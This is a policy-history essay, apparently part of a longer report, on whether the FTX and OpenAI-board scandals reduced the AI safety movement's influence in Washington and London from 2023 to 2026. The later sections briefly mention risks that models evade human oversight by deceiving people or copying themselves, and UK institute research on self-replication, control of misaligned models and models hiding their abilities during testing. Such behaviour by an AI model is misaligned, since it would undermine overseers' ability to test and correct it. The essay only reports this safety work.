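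The links were already public. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Byline Times published findings by The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group, in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). The article reported that Christiano was a director of Ought, a nonprofit that had received $5 million from the FTX fund in 2022, and put Krueger's funding from EA bodies at about $2.3 million. In *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), The Citizens asked why people "so deep in Effective Altruism money" had a central role in policy when researchers with other views did not. The department responsible for the taskforce did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Three days after the article appeared, the government made the taskforce permanent.

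A critic's article had raised the FTX connection publicly, with no visible effect. That is useful evidence, but the article came too late to change the guest list, and a prime minister was very unlikely to cancel an international summit because of it. Officials could have had private doubts earlier.

Parliament seems to have worried more about other things. On 12 September 2023, during the *Large language models* inquiry, the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Hogarth about conflicts of interest arising from his investments in AI companies. He replied that he had reviewed them all with the department's top civil servant and sold some at a cost to himself. After the summit, MPs asked Clifford whether China had really signed up. They asked Emran Mian, a senior civil servant who appeared with him, about organisations that had felt left out and about the lack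 of an AI bill. All of these questions could have come up even if the government's advisory board had included no effective altruists.

### Would influence have grown faster without the scandal?

The growth in AI safety's influence does not show that FTX did no harm, because ChatGPT could have masked the damage. The more that ChatGPT and other forces increased this influence, the more harm they could have masked. For example, if ChatGPT led to ten extra meetings between advocates and ministers, and distrust caused by FTX prevented four, advocates would still have ended the year with a net gain of six.

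ChatGPT strongly influenced the debate over AI. DIGIT, a technology news site, credits it with starting the surge of interest in AI and intensifying the argument over regulation. The chair of the Lords committee also said the public became aware of language models when ChatGPT arrived. ITPro Today describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" by June 2023.

The British government had few experts to turn to. When Hogarth arrived that month, his department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. By September he had ten, and he told the Lords that private companies were offering such people ten times as much money. With so few candidates, the government might have distrusted effective altruists and hired them anyway, because many of the people who had studied catastrophic AI risk before 2023 had worked for EA-funded groups. If so, the distrust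 would have begun to matter only once officials had other experts to choose from.

Comparing AI safety with AI ethics partly avoids this problem. ChatGPT also increased interest in bias, misinformation and other harms that ethics groups studied, but there was no reason for FTX's collapse to damage those groups' reputation. If the collapse had seriously held AI safety back, ethics groups should have benefited most from the new interest. In Britain they seem to have benefited less than safety groups. Church in Parliament's *Archbishop of York asks about role of civil societies* (2023) records that, as early as June, the archbishop raised civil society's place in the debate and his concern about who would attend the summit. The Citizens complained that the summit put a far-off apocalypse ahead of harms already happening.

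Mian told the MPs that the split between the two camps was "massively oversold". The government had invited civil society groups, and one of the opening presentations at Bletchley, on bias, showed a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed working class. Still, Clifford agreed that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk. The ethics camp did better in Washington, since Biden's order also dealt with discrimination and many other present-day problems.

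The British half of this comparison is probably the best evidence that FTX did little damage in 2023. The camp whose donor had been disgraced still set much of the agenda, while the other camp had to ask to be included. But AI companies may have had their own reasons to focus on future dangers, as The Citizens argued, and the government needed those companies to attend. The companies' support could have outweighed a real loss of trust in EA.

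Advocates also failed to get an AI bill in Britain, which one might expect if officials distrusted them because of FTX. Mian said that existing regulators already had enough powers and that the government had seen no evidence to the contrary. Civil servants don't always give the whole reason, but the Commons committee, which had recommended a narrow bill on its own account, got the same answer.

Even the insults aimed at AI safety were mostly unrelated to FTX. Martin noticed that some people in technology had started to mock believers in existential risk as "doomers", a name that refers to their predictions rather than their donors. His own worry, which someone could share without having heard of Bankman-Fried, was that exaggerated fears would divert effort from practical problems. He wrote that a decade or two earlier, governments had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came and had paid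 too little attention to everyday software flaws.

AI safety therefore does not seem to have lost much access to the British government in the year after FTX collapsed, and it clearly did not lose all its credibility. A moderate loss of credibility is harder to rule out, because doing so would require something like a record of what officials thought of EA-linked advisers before and after November 2022, and no such record seems to exist.

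### The six months after the OpenAI crisis

AI safety kept its momentum after OpenAI's board fired Altman. By about February 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute had begun testing advanced models before their release. In May the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that it had more than 30 technical researchers and was planning staff exchanges with a partner institute. The second international summit went ahead in Seoul the same month.

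Much of this would have happened anyway. Mian had told MPs in November that the British institute's funding would continue at the same level until the end of the decade, so its growth in early 2024 mostly carried out decisions that ministers had made before the board crisis. The US institute's appointment of Christiano as its head of AI safety is better evidence because it was a new decision. It came in April 2024, five months after critics had blamed EA for the chaos at OpenAI.

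## Is there direct evidence that the scandals closed doors in Washington?

There is very little direct evidence that the scandals closed doors in Washington. Reporters found plenty of hostility to effective altruism there in 2023 and 2024. They found few cases in which an AI safety advocate might have lost a job, a grant or a meeting because of it, and none in which FTX or the OpenAI board was clearly the reason. The lack of clear cases is weaker evidence that the scandals did no harm than it might seem, because aides who stop returning someone's calls rarely tell a reporter.

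### Who had heard about FTX?

In *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, West (2023) compiled the survey results available that June. Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, had commissioned a survey of university students between November 2022 and February 2023. Most had never come across EA. Of the 233 who had, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA meant or where they had first heard of it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. One reader of the post also pointed out that the questions were a poor way to detect damage. A student who had heard of EA in 2021 and thought less of it after the bankruptcy could have answered both without mentioning FTX.

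Rethink Priorities got similar results from the American public. Few people knew about EA, and about 99% of those who did never mentioned FTX. Their attitudes were positive and may have improved since the collapse. People who knew about both were much more negative. West reports that their average attitude was 1.5 standard deviations lower (d = −1.5). If attitudes followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 93% of people who knew only about EA would have been more favourable than the average person who knew about both. The estimate is very uncertain because hardly anyone knew about both.

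This is a crude version of the audience test, and the result is what we would expect if the scandals were to blame. But people who already disliked EA may have been more likely to notice that Bankman-Fried belonged to it.

A congressional aide who works on AI is much more likely than a student to know about both. Rethink Priorities surveyed some "elite" groups (educated and well-informed Americans) in February and March 2023, but West gives no separate figures for them. The claim most relevant to Washington is secondhand. West had heard claims that FTX had "unusually spooked" people who work in policy. He found this plausible, but suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how much outsiders cared about the movement's troubles.

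Some specialists still had not made the connection a year later. In January 2024, two months after the OpenAI crisis, VentureBeat interviewed Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. He had heard of EA but seemed to think it was an ethical AI organisation.

The damage was much easier to see inside the movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed EA members in December 2022, and more than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leaders. Of 951 members who rated their satisfaction with EA both before and after FTX's collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one. West nevertheless concluded that FTX had not much affected attitudes to EA overall.

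*How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, a reply posted in October 2023, disputed this with data on people's behavior. New giving pledges had fallen by about 70% from the year before. The number of donors to EA Funds, which pools donations for EA causes, had grown year on year in every month since 2017. From December 2022 it fell, and by September 2023 it was about 20% lower than a year earlier. The movement's newsletter went from gaining 289 subscribers a month to losing 153. The same December survey had also found that 38% of members were less likely to associate with EA because of the crisis, a result that West's summary left out.

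The reply makes a convincing case that EA shrank. Its author left open how much of the fall came from disillusionment and how much from the loss of FTX's money, which had paid for a lot of recruitment. Its figures also don't measure AI safety. West's best guess, from conversations with fundraisers, was that donations to particular causes had hardly suffered, while building the EA community had become somewhat harder to fund. Neither post surveyed legislators or their staff, and a drop in EA newsletter readership is weak evidence about whether a Senate office would still take advice from RAND.

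### The Horizon investigation

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which gave any official who wanted to drop EA-funded advisers a reason to do so. Besides the fellows advising the three senators leading on AI legislation, Bordelon found one in the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. That fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked, or had worked, at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees important to any AI law.

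The article described access that grew after FTX failed. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon calls a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not final. Alstott may also have worried about appearances, but five months after the bankruptcy congressional staff were evidently still willing to hear from him. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risk, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

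Bordelon asked the offices about their fellows. Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's office benefited from the fellows. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Todd Young's office was more defensive, saying its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. No office told Politico it would dismiss a fellow.

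The scandals don't seem to have closed doors in the weeks after the OpenAI crisis either. Bordelon's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, written around the end of 2023, still reported staff funded by Open Philanthropy in all three senators' offices. It quotes a biosecurity researcher who called the network "an epic infiltration", and describes effective altruists as dominating Washington's approach to AI. The critics Bordelon quotes had reason to exaggerate, since they were competing with EA-funded experts for attention. Even so, this is the opposite of what one would expect to hear about a group that had just lost its access.

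### What the critics objected to

Bordelon's October article mentions FTX once, in a clause explaining that Bankman-Fried had made EA famous. The people he interviewed had other complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, thought fellows had a conflict of interest if they worked on laws in which their funder had a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure of who was paying. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group using a separate foundation to fund foreign policy experts in Congress.

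Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden White House's proposals on AI rights, compared Open Philanthropy's network in Washington with a similar one that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had built. "It's the same playbook," he said. Schmidt's network had drawn this kind of criticism without a scandal like FTX, so Open Philanthropy's would probably have drawn it even without FTX.

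In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) covered Politico's findings four days later as a story about technology money. For comparison, she cited the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. She did not mention FTX or effective altruism.

Other critics thought EA distracted Congress from harms that were already happening. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, privacy and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had financial links to Open Philanthropy or its founder. Some lawmakers shared her concern about neglecting existing harms. Representative Valerie Foushee called extinction scenarios distractions "from the world of science fiction". Representative Ted Lieu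 believed the people warning him were sincere, but wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition.

*DC vs. Silicon Valley* also describes a culture clash. Bordelon's sources described young, mostly white and male newcomers who lived in group houses and believed they were saving the world. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, called EA a "cult" and joked that its members liked to go by three initials, as "SBF" had. Her joke is one of the few references to Bankman-Fried in a very long article. The article does not mention the firing of Sam Altman, which had happened only weeks earlier.

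The scandals may have made some difference to these complaints. Readers knew the name "effective altruism" partly because of FTX, which may have encouraged editors to run long articles about it. The word "cult" may also have come to mind more easily after the bankruptcy. Roel Dobbe, a researcher in the Netherlands, told Bordelon that he had stopped describing his own work as "AI safety" because it was now "a tainted word", though he blamed EA's takeover of the field and did not mention the scandals. But critics could already have objected to the money, the company ties and the neglect of present harms before November 2022. Open Philanthropy, for example, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

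### Two disputes at NIST

Hostility to EA came closest to having a practical effect at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal science agency that housed the new US AI Safety Institute.

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for its AI Safety Institute. They included the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, they criticised NIST for planning grants without announcing a competition and complained that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and fail to provide evidence for their claims. They did not name the groups NIST was considering, but two anonymous sources told Politico that one was RAND. A footnote in the letter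 cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not been peer reviewed.

Both sources said that RAND's links to Open Philanthropy and its growing interest in existential risk worried lawmakers and committee staff. If they were right, this was a case of EA stigma, in which distrust of a funder counted against an organisation it had funded. But one source worked on AI policy at a major technology company and may have had an interest in weakening RAND. The committee's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that the letter was about RAND.

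The dates also fit the explanation that the committee objected to how NIST handled the grants. NIST staff told the committee about the planned grants on 2 November, two weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman, but didn't mention them at a public meeting on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. A committee that oversees a science agency would probably object to grants awarded without competition, whoever received them. The committee can't have had a rule against EA money either, since Bordelon had found a Horizon fellow on its staff two months earlier.

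NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions. A competition would have removed RAND's head start but still let it apply. RAND had excellent access elsewhere that autumn. Jason Matheny, its chief executive, told colleagues in October that RAND's analysis had informed Biden's forthcoming executive order and new export controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Matheny left Anthropic's trust at the end of 2023. Criticism of RAND's company ties may have contributed, but VentureBeat, which reported the departure, gives no reason.

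The second dispute concerned Paul Christiano. In March 2024, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign if he got a senior job at the institute. Its two anonymous sources said staff feared his association with EA would compromise the agency's objectivity. One added that managers had rushed the appointment through without telling anyone, which could have annoyed staff whatever Christiano believed.

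This is the clearest accusation of EA stigma in the Washington reporting, because staff reportedly objected to Christiano's association with EA itself. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists sympathized with the staff's concerns but thought Christiano was "extremely qualified" to test models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed Christiano anyway on 16 April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Ars Technica then looked for public statements from NIST employees suggesting that they might leave and found none. Someone may still have left quietly, since the Commerce Department doesn't comment on staffing. The sources had said that the choice came directly from Raimondo. If NIST's scientists had made the decision, Christiano might well have lost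 the job, so his appointment shows that the stigma did not sway Raimondo but is weaker evidence about how common the stigma was.

### Horizon after the publicity

The Horizon fellowship is the best place to look for a delayed effect, because it depends on government offices agreeing to host its fellows. Politico made the fellowship's funding public in October 2023, and Altman's firing a month later gave wary offices a second reason to refuse them.

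The Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship grew. Horizon's early 2026 job notice, *Senior Program Associate*, says that more than 80 fellows had started full-time placements since 2022, roughly 20 a year. Horizon was placing another 35 in 2026, its largest group so far. By July 2026 it was recruiting for 2027, as Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) shows, but that was before the attacks on EA by Trump officials that Forlini describes.

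Horizon's hosts included many Republicans. In autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and others at the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank. The article was critical and put EA in the headline, but it repeated a familiar criticism, Stretton's 2023 remark about conflicts of interest, and did not mention FTX or the OpenAI board.

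These numbers measure access better than trust. Horizon pays its fellows' salaries, as a 1970 law allows, so an office that turns one down gives up free expert help. Such help is scarce. As late as October 2026, Irwin could find no House member who directly employed someone to work only on AI (*Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, 2026). A chief of staff who dislikes EA might therefore still take a fellow. Growth also depends on donors, and Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times its original funding.

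Comparing Horizon with a similar programme that has no EA reputation could help show whether the scandals hurt EA-linked programmes in particular. TechCongress, an older fellowship, placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Horizon's 35 placements include agencies and think tanks, so the totals aren't directly comparable. A proper test would compare how often offices turned down each programme's fellows before and after the scandals.

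A placement also doesn't show that a fellow changed anything. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. Many effective altruists favour restricting chip exports to China, but so do national security hawks with no connection to EA. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped with the bill and got no answer.

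### Doors that may have closed quietly

Horizon's placement rate doesn't show how many offices refused its fellows. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, an advertisement on EA's own website, promises a "100% placement success rate". That could be true even if half the offices in Congress refused to consider a Horizon fellow, as long as the other half had enough places. A record of meetings likewise wouldn't show how many requests were refused. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Bordelon of rumours that EA's advocates were "having trouble getting through" in Washington. He attributed this to arrogance and to huge demands in a city used to modest ones. Those would have been problems for them with or without Bankman-Fried.

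Some people may also have kept their access by dropping the EA label. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the Horizon fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. By October 2023 that wording no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the programme. Horizon may have changed it for any number of reasons. But if the 38% of EA members who felt less inclined to associate with the movement included people in Washington, officials may have kept meeting effective altruists without realising it. In that case the damaged reputation would have reduced EA's recognition but done very little harm to AI safety.

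Fear of losing EA's money may also have kept some hostility out of the press. Several of the researchers who criticised the movement to Politico asked for anonymity because they or their employers depended on EA-linked grants. Their caution suggests that Open Philanthropy was still powerful at the end of 2023, and that people in Washington distrusted the movement more than they were willing to say on the record.

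A large and general loss of access would have shown up in unfilled fellowships, blocked appointments and cancelled testimony, but a few lost meetings in each office would be easy to miss. Horizon presumably knows which offices have turned it down, and emails inside NIST might show why staff objected to Christiano and whether his or RAND's links to EA affected any decisions. Outsiders can request those emails under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act doesn't apply to Congress, where most of the quiet refusals would have happened.

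## What did AI safety lose in 2025?

In 2025 AI safety lost the only federal rule that made American companies report on their most powerful models, and governments stopped treating catastrophic risk as the main subject of their AI summits. But the British and American testing institutes continued testing under new names, and Congress refused to stop states from regulating AI.

### The position in May 2024

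The Seoul summit of May 2024 is a good baseline, because companies promised more there than they had at Bletchley Park. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and the thresholds at which they would consider them intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This was a conditional version of the pause that the open letter of March 2023 had asked for. But each company would set its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise.

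The next day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks in time to discuss them at the next summit, in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these risks included a model's ability "to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself. The United States, India and France signed the agreement. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

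Governments were still making new commitments on loss of control at the Seoul summit, six months after the OpenAI board crisis and 18 months after FTX collapsed. AI safety's first big loss came in January 2025, so anyone who blames it on those scandals has to explain why governments made these commitments first.

### Washington changes course

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its reporting requirements, on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed rules for the reports in September 2024 but never finished them.

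The repeal was a real loss, and it came just as the rule was about to matter. Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released four weeks after the repeal, took several times more computation than the order's threshold. Advocates could do little to prevent the repeal, since a president can cancel a predecessor's order without Congress.

Vice President JD Vance set out the new approach at the Paris summit on 11 February, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" and warning that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations.

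The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. It called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and Kraus notes that it recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risks. But it also backed several things that AI safety groups had wanted for years: research into how models work internally and how to control them, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The government would study the dangers of AI without requiring AI companies to do much about them. This was a defeat for groups whose main aim was binding rules, though those that mostly wanted research and testing could be fairly satisfied.

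### From Paris to New Delhi

The French hosts called their meeting the AI Action Summit and made safety one of several themes. The final declaration included a short paragraph on safety, which acknowledged the voluntary commitments made in Seoul, but omitted the shared thresholds that governments had said they would work on before Paris. That omission was probably AI safety's most important loss at the summit, although the press paid more attention to the United States and Britain refusing to sign.

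The two governments refused for different reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation. The British government said that the text lacked "practical clarity", as Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reports, and that it did not properly address the harder questions about national security. A government that cared a great deal about catastrophic risk could have refused to sign for the reasons Britain gave, so Britain's refusal is poor evidence that it had abandoned AI safety.

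The companies' promises also remained in place after the mood changed, at least on paper. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined the original 16 by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit opened.

Other international bodies also put less emphasis on safety that year. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies had produced a code of conduct that covered tests for "self-replicating" models. The G7's June 2025 statement on AI did not use the word "safety", according to Kraus, and focused mainly on concerns about electricity grids and people missing out on the technology. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

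India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI, partly because it committed them to very little. Leading companies made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These are useful, but very different from a promise to withhold a dangerous model. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

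The scientific report on AI risks that came out of Bletchley Park survived. Yoshua Bengio's team published its second edition about two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Governments were still willing to pay for a shared account of the evidence, but they were no longer trying to agree on what level of risk should make a company stop.

### New names for the testing institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Its work changed somewhat, although Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it "won't change". The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would study problems like AI-generated images of child abuse, and it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus points out that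 the government had promised in 2023 that it would study bias and misinformation. But those were mainly the concerns of the AI ethics camp, so AI safety lost little when the institute dropped them.

Computing took the new name to mean that the institute would concentrate on cybersecurity and crime instead of the risks of AI in general. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) contradicted this in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, saying the government had to consider that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute's later research supports Kyle. UK AISI's *About* page lists work on alignment, on controlling models that are somewhat misaligned, and on whether a model could copy itself or escape human control. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) adds that staff built a test for early signs of self-replication and looked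 for ways to catch models that hide their abilities during testing.

The American institute's mandate changed more. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The statement did not mention loss of human control, which the United States had recognised in Seoul a year earlier as a possible severe risk. CAISI would look for hidden malicious behaviour, but mainly in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. It would also guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which would directly oppose some of the policies AI safety groups sought in Europe.

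| | Before the new name | After the new name |
|---|---|---|
| UK mandate | Severe risks, plus bias and misinformation | Severe risks, including loss of control, plus crime |
| UK money | £100 million for the original taskforce | £66 million a year |
| UK technical staff | More than 30 | More than 100 |
| UK testing | By April 2024, one of four developers had given the promised early access | More than 30 models tested in total, with access agreements with the main developers |
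| US mandate | Safety research, testing and guidance | National security testing, voluntary standards, opposition to foreign regulation |
| US money | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |
| US staff | Small team | Small team, with departures and no permanent director since July 2026 |
| US testing | Agreements with two companies | Agreements with five companies, and more than 40 evaluations in total |

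The British institute clearly grew. Its parent department, DSIT, reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its access to models also improved. In late April 2024, three of the four developers that had promised at Bletchley to give early access had still not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations to get Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government has an interest in praising its own institute, but it is unlikely to have tripled the technical staff of a body it wanted to wind down. In July 2026 it moved the institute into the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister,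 according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

UK AISI's new interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* presented the appointment as confirming the institute's focus on national security. That focus could eventually displace research on loss of control, but it had not by the end of 2025.

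Testing expanded in Washington too. CAISI renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had welcomed the institute's new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of its "core mission". The group had reason to be polite because it wanted the institute to survive, but it was largely right about testing.

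CAISI's budget was already small under Biden. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. That money now had to cover five companies instead of two.

The worst damage to the American institute, CAISI, came in 2026, a year after it dropped the word "safety" from its name. On 2 June Trump signed an order telling the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. Reports followed that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its own results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let it continue (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November CAISI was still not publishing, and two former officials said the White House had asked its staff to report informally to a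 White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). CAISI had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A government can still learn from secret tests that a model is dangerous, but outside researchers can't check the results, and advocates can't use them to argue for a law.

The centre also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the job within days in April 2026, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, though a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Burns's removal is the closest this history comes to a case of EA stigma, because Anthropic has well-known EA ties.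 But Anthropic had also quarrelled with the administration, and the reported objection was to Burns's former employer, not to effective altruism.

Congress was friendlier to the centre. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give it a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wanted $100 million, ten times the centre's existing budget, but withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, even though she had signed the December 2023 letter complaining about secretive AI safety groups and NIST's grant plans.

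### The fight over state laws

AI safety's biggest success of 2025 was the defeat of a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May as part of a budget bill. It would have preempted state laws without setting federal rules to replace them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Opposition to the moratorium was broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors and a large group of state legislators had written to Congress against it. Child protection groups feared losing laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law that protects their voices from AI imitation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, briefly accepted a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. She then abandoned the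 compromise and proposed the amendment that removed the provision entirely. AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, also campaigned against the moratorium.

The margin overstates how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, since even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear he had lost. It is also hard to say how much credit AI safety groups deserve. They got exactly what they asked for, so the vote counts as a complete success on preference attainment. But governors defending their states' powers and parents worried about chatbots would have opposed the moratorium anyway, and the coalition might well have won without anyone who cared about extinction.

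Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress acted. But state legislators considering a new AI bill now had to consider the risk of a lawsuit and a loss of funding, which could deter them from pursuing it without leaving any record of a defeat.

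The order also called for federal legislation to override state laws. By June 2026 the terms were better for AI safety than a year earlier, when the House had offered the states nothing in return for overriding their laws. Roll Call describes a draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, that would override many state laws but also set federal safety rules for frontier models and make the testing centre permanent.

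### The reasons officials gave

None of the main official statements behind these changes mentions FTX, the OpenAI board or effective altruism. In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order, which it said held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Lutnick justified the new American institute by saying "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Vance's speech in Paris and the AI Action Plan attacked regulation and ideological bias. In his December order, Trump objected to conflicting state rules and to laws that he said would force AI models to give politically slanted answers. In London, Kyle said the word "security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks and matched what the public expected of it.

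American officials distrusted the phrase "AI safety", but they associated it with the rival AI ethics camp. According to Kraus, some Republicans believed it was a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship about race and gender. AI safety seems to have suffered here because it shared a name and an executive order with the ethics camp.

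Officials don't always give their real reasons, and an aide who privately thought effective altruists were frauds could still have written a press release about innovation. But Trump's officials have usually been willing to insult people they distrust. By September 2026 they were attacking effective altruism by name, and they could have done so in 2025 if they had thought it would help.

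## What else could explain the losses of 2025?

Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order more than a year before he did, and that promise explains most of what AI safety lost in Washington. Company lobbying, rivalry with China and hopes for economic growth also worked against AI safety, and no AI disaster had yet frightened politicians into acting. All of this could have happened even if FTX had stayed solvent. EA's bad reputation may have made these factors stronger, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

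### A new president

Trump made the promise at a rally in Iowa in December 2023. According to The Washington Times (2024), he said he would cancel the order on his first day back in office and ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens". Biden's order and Altman's firing had both happened only weeks earlier, so he could have been reacting to either, but his wording fits only the order. Someone reacting to the firing would more likely have complained about activists wrecking a successful American company, as Coinbase's Brian Armstrong had.

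A new president has an obvious motive to undo a rival party's work, and AI safety's biggest American success was an executive order issued by Biden. Baumgartner and colleagues found that even in Congress, defenders of a policy usually lose once the White House wants it changed, and Trump could revoke Biden's order without Congress.

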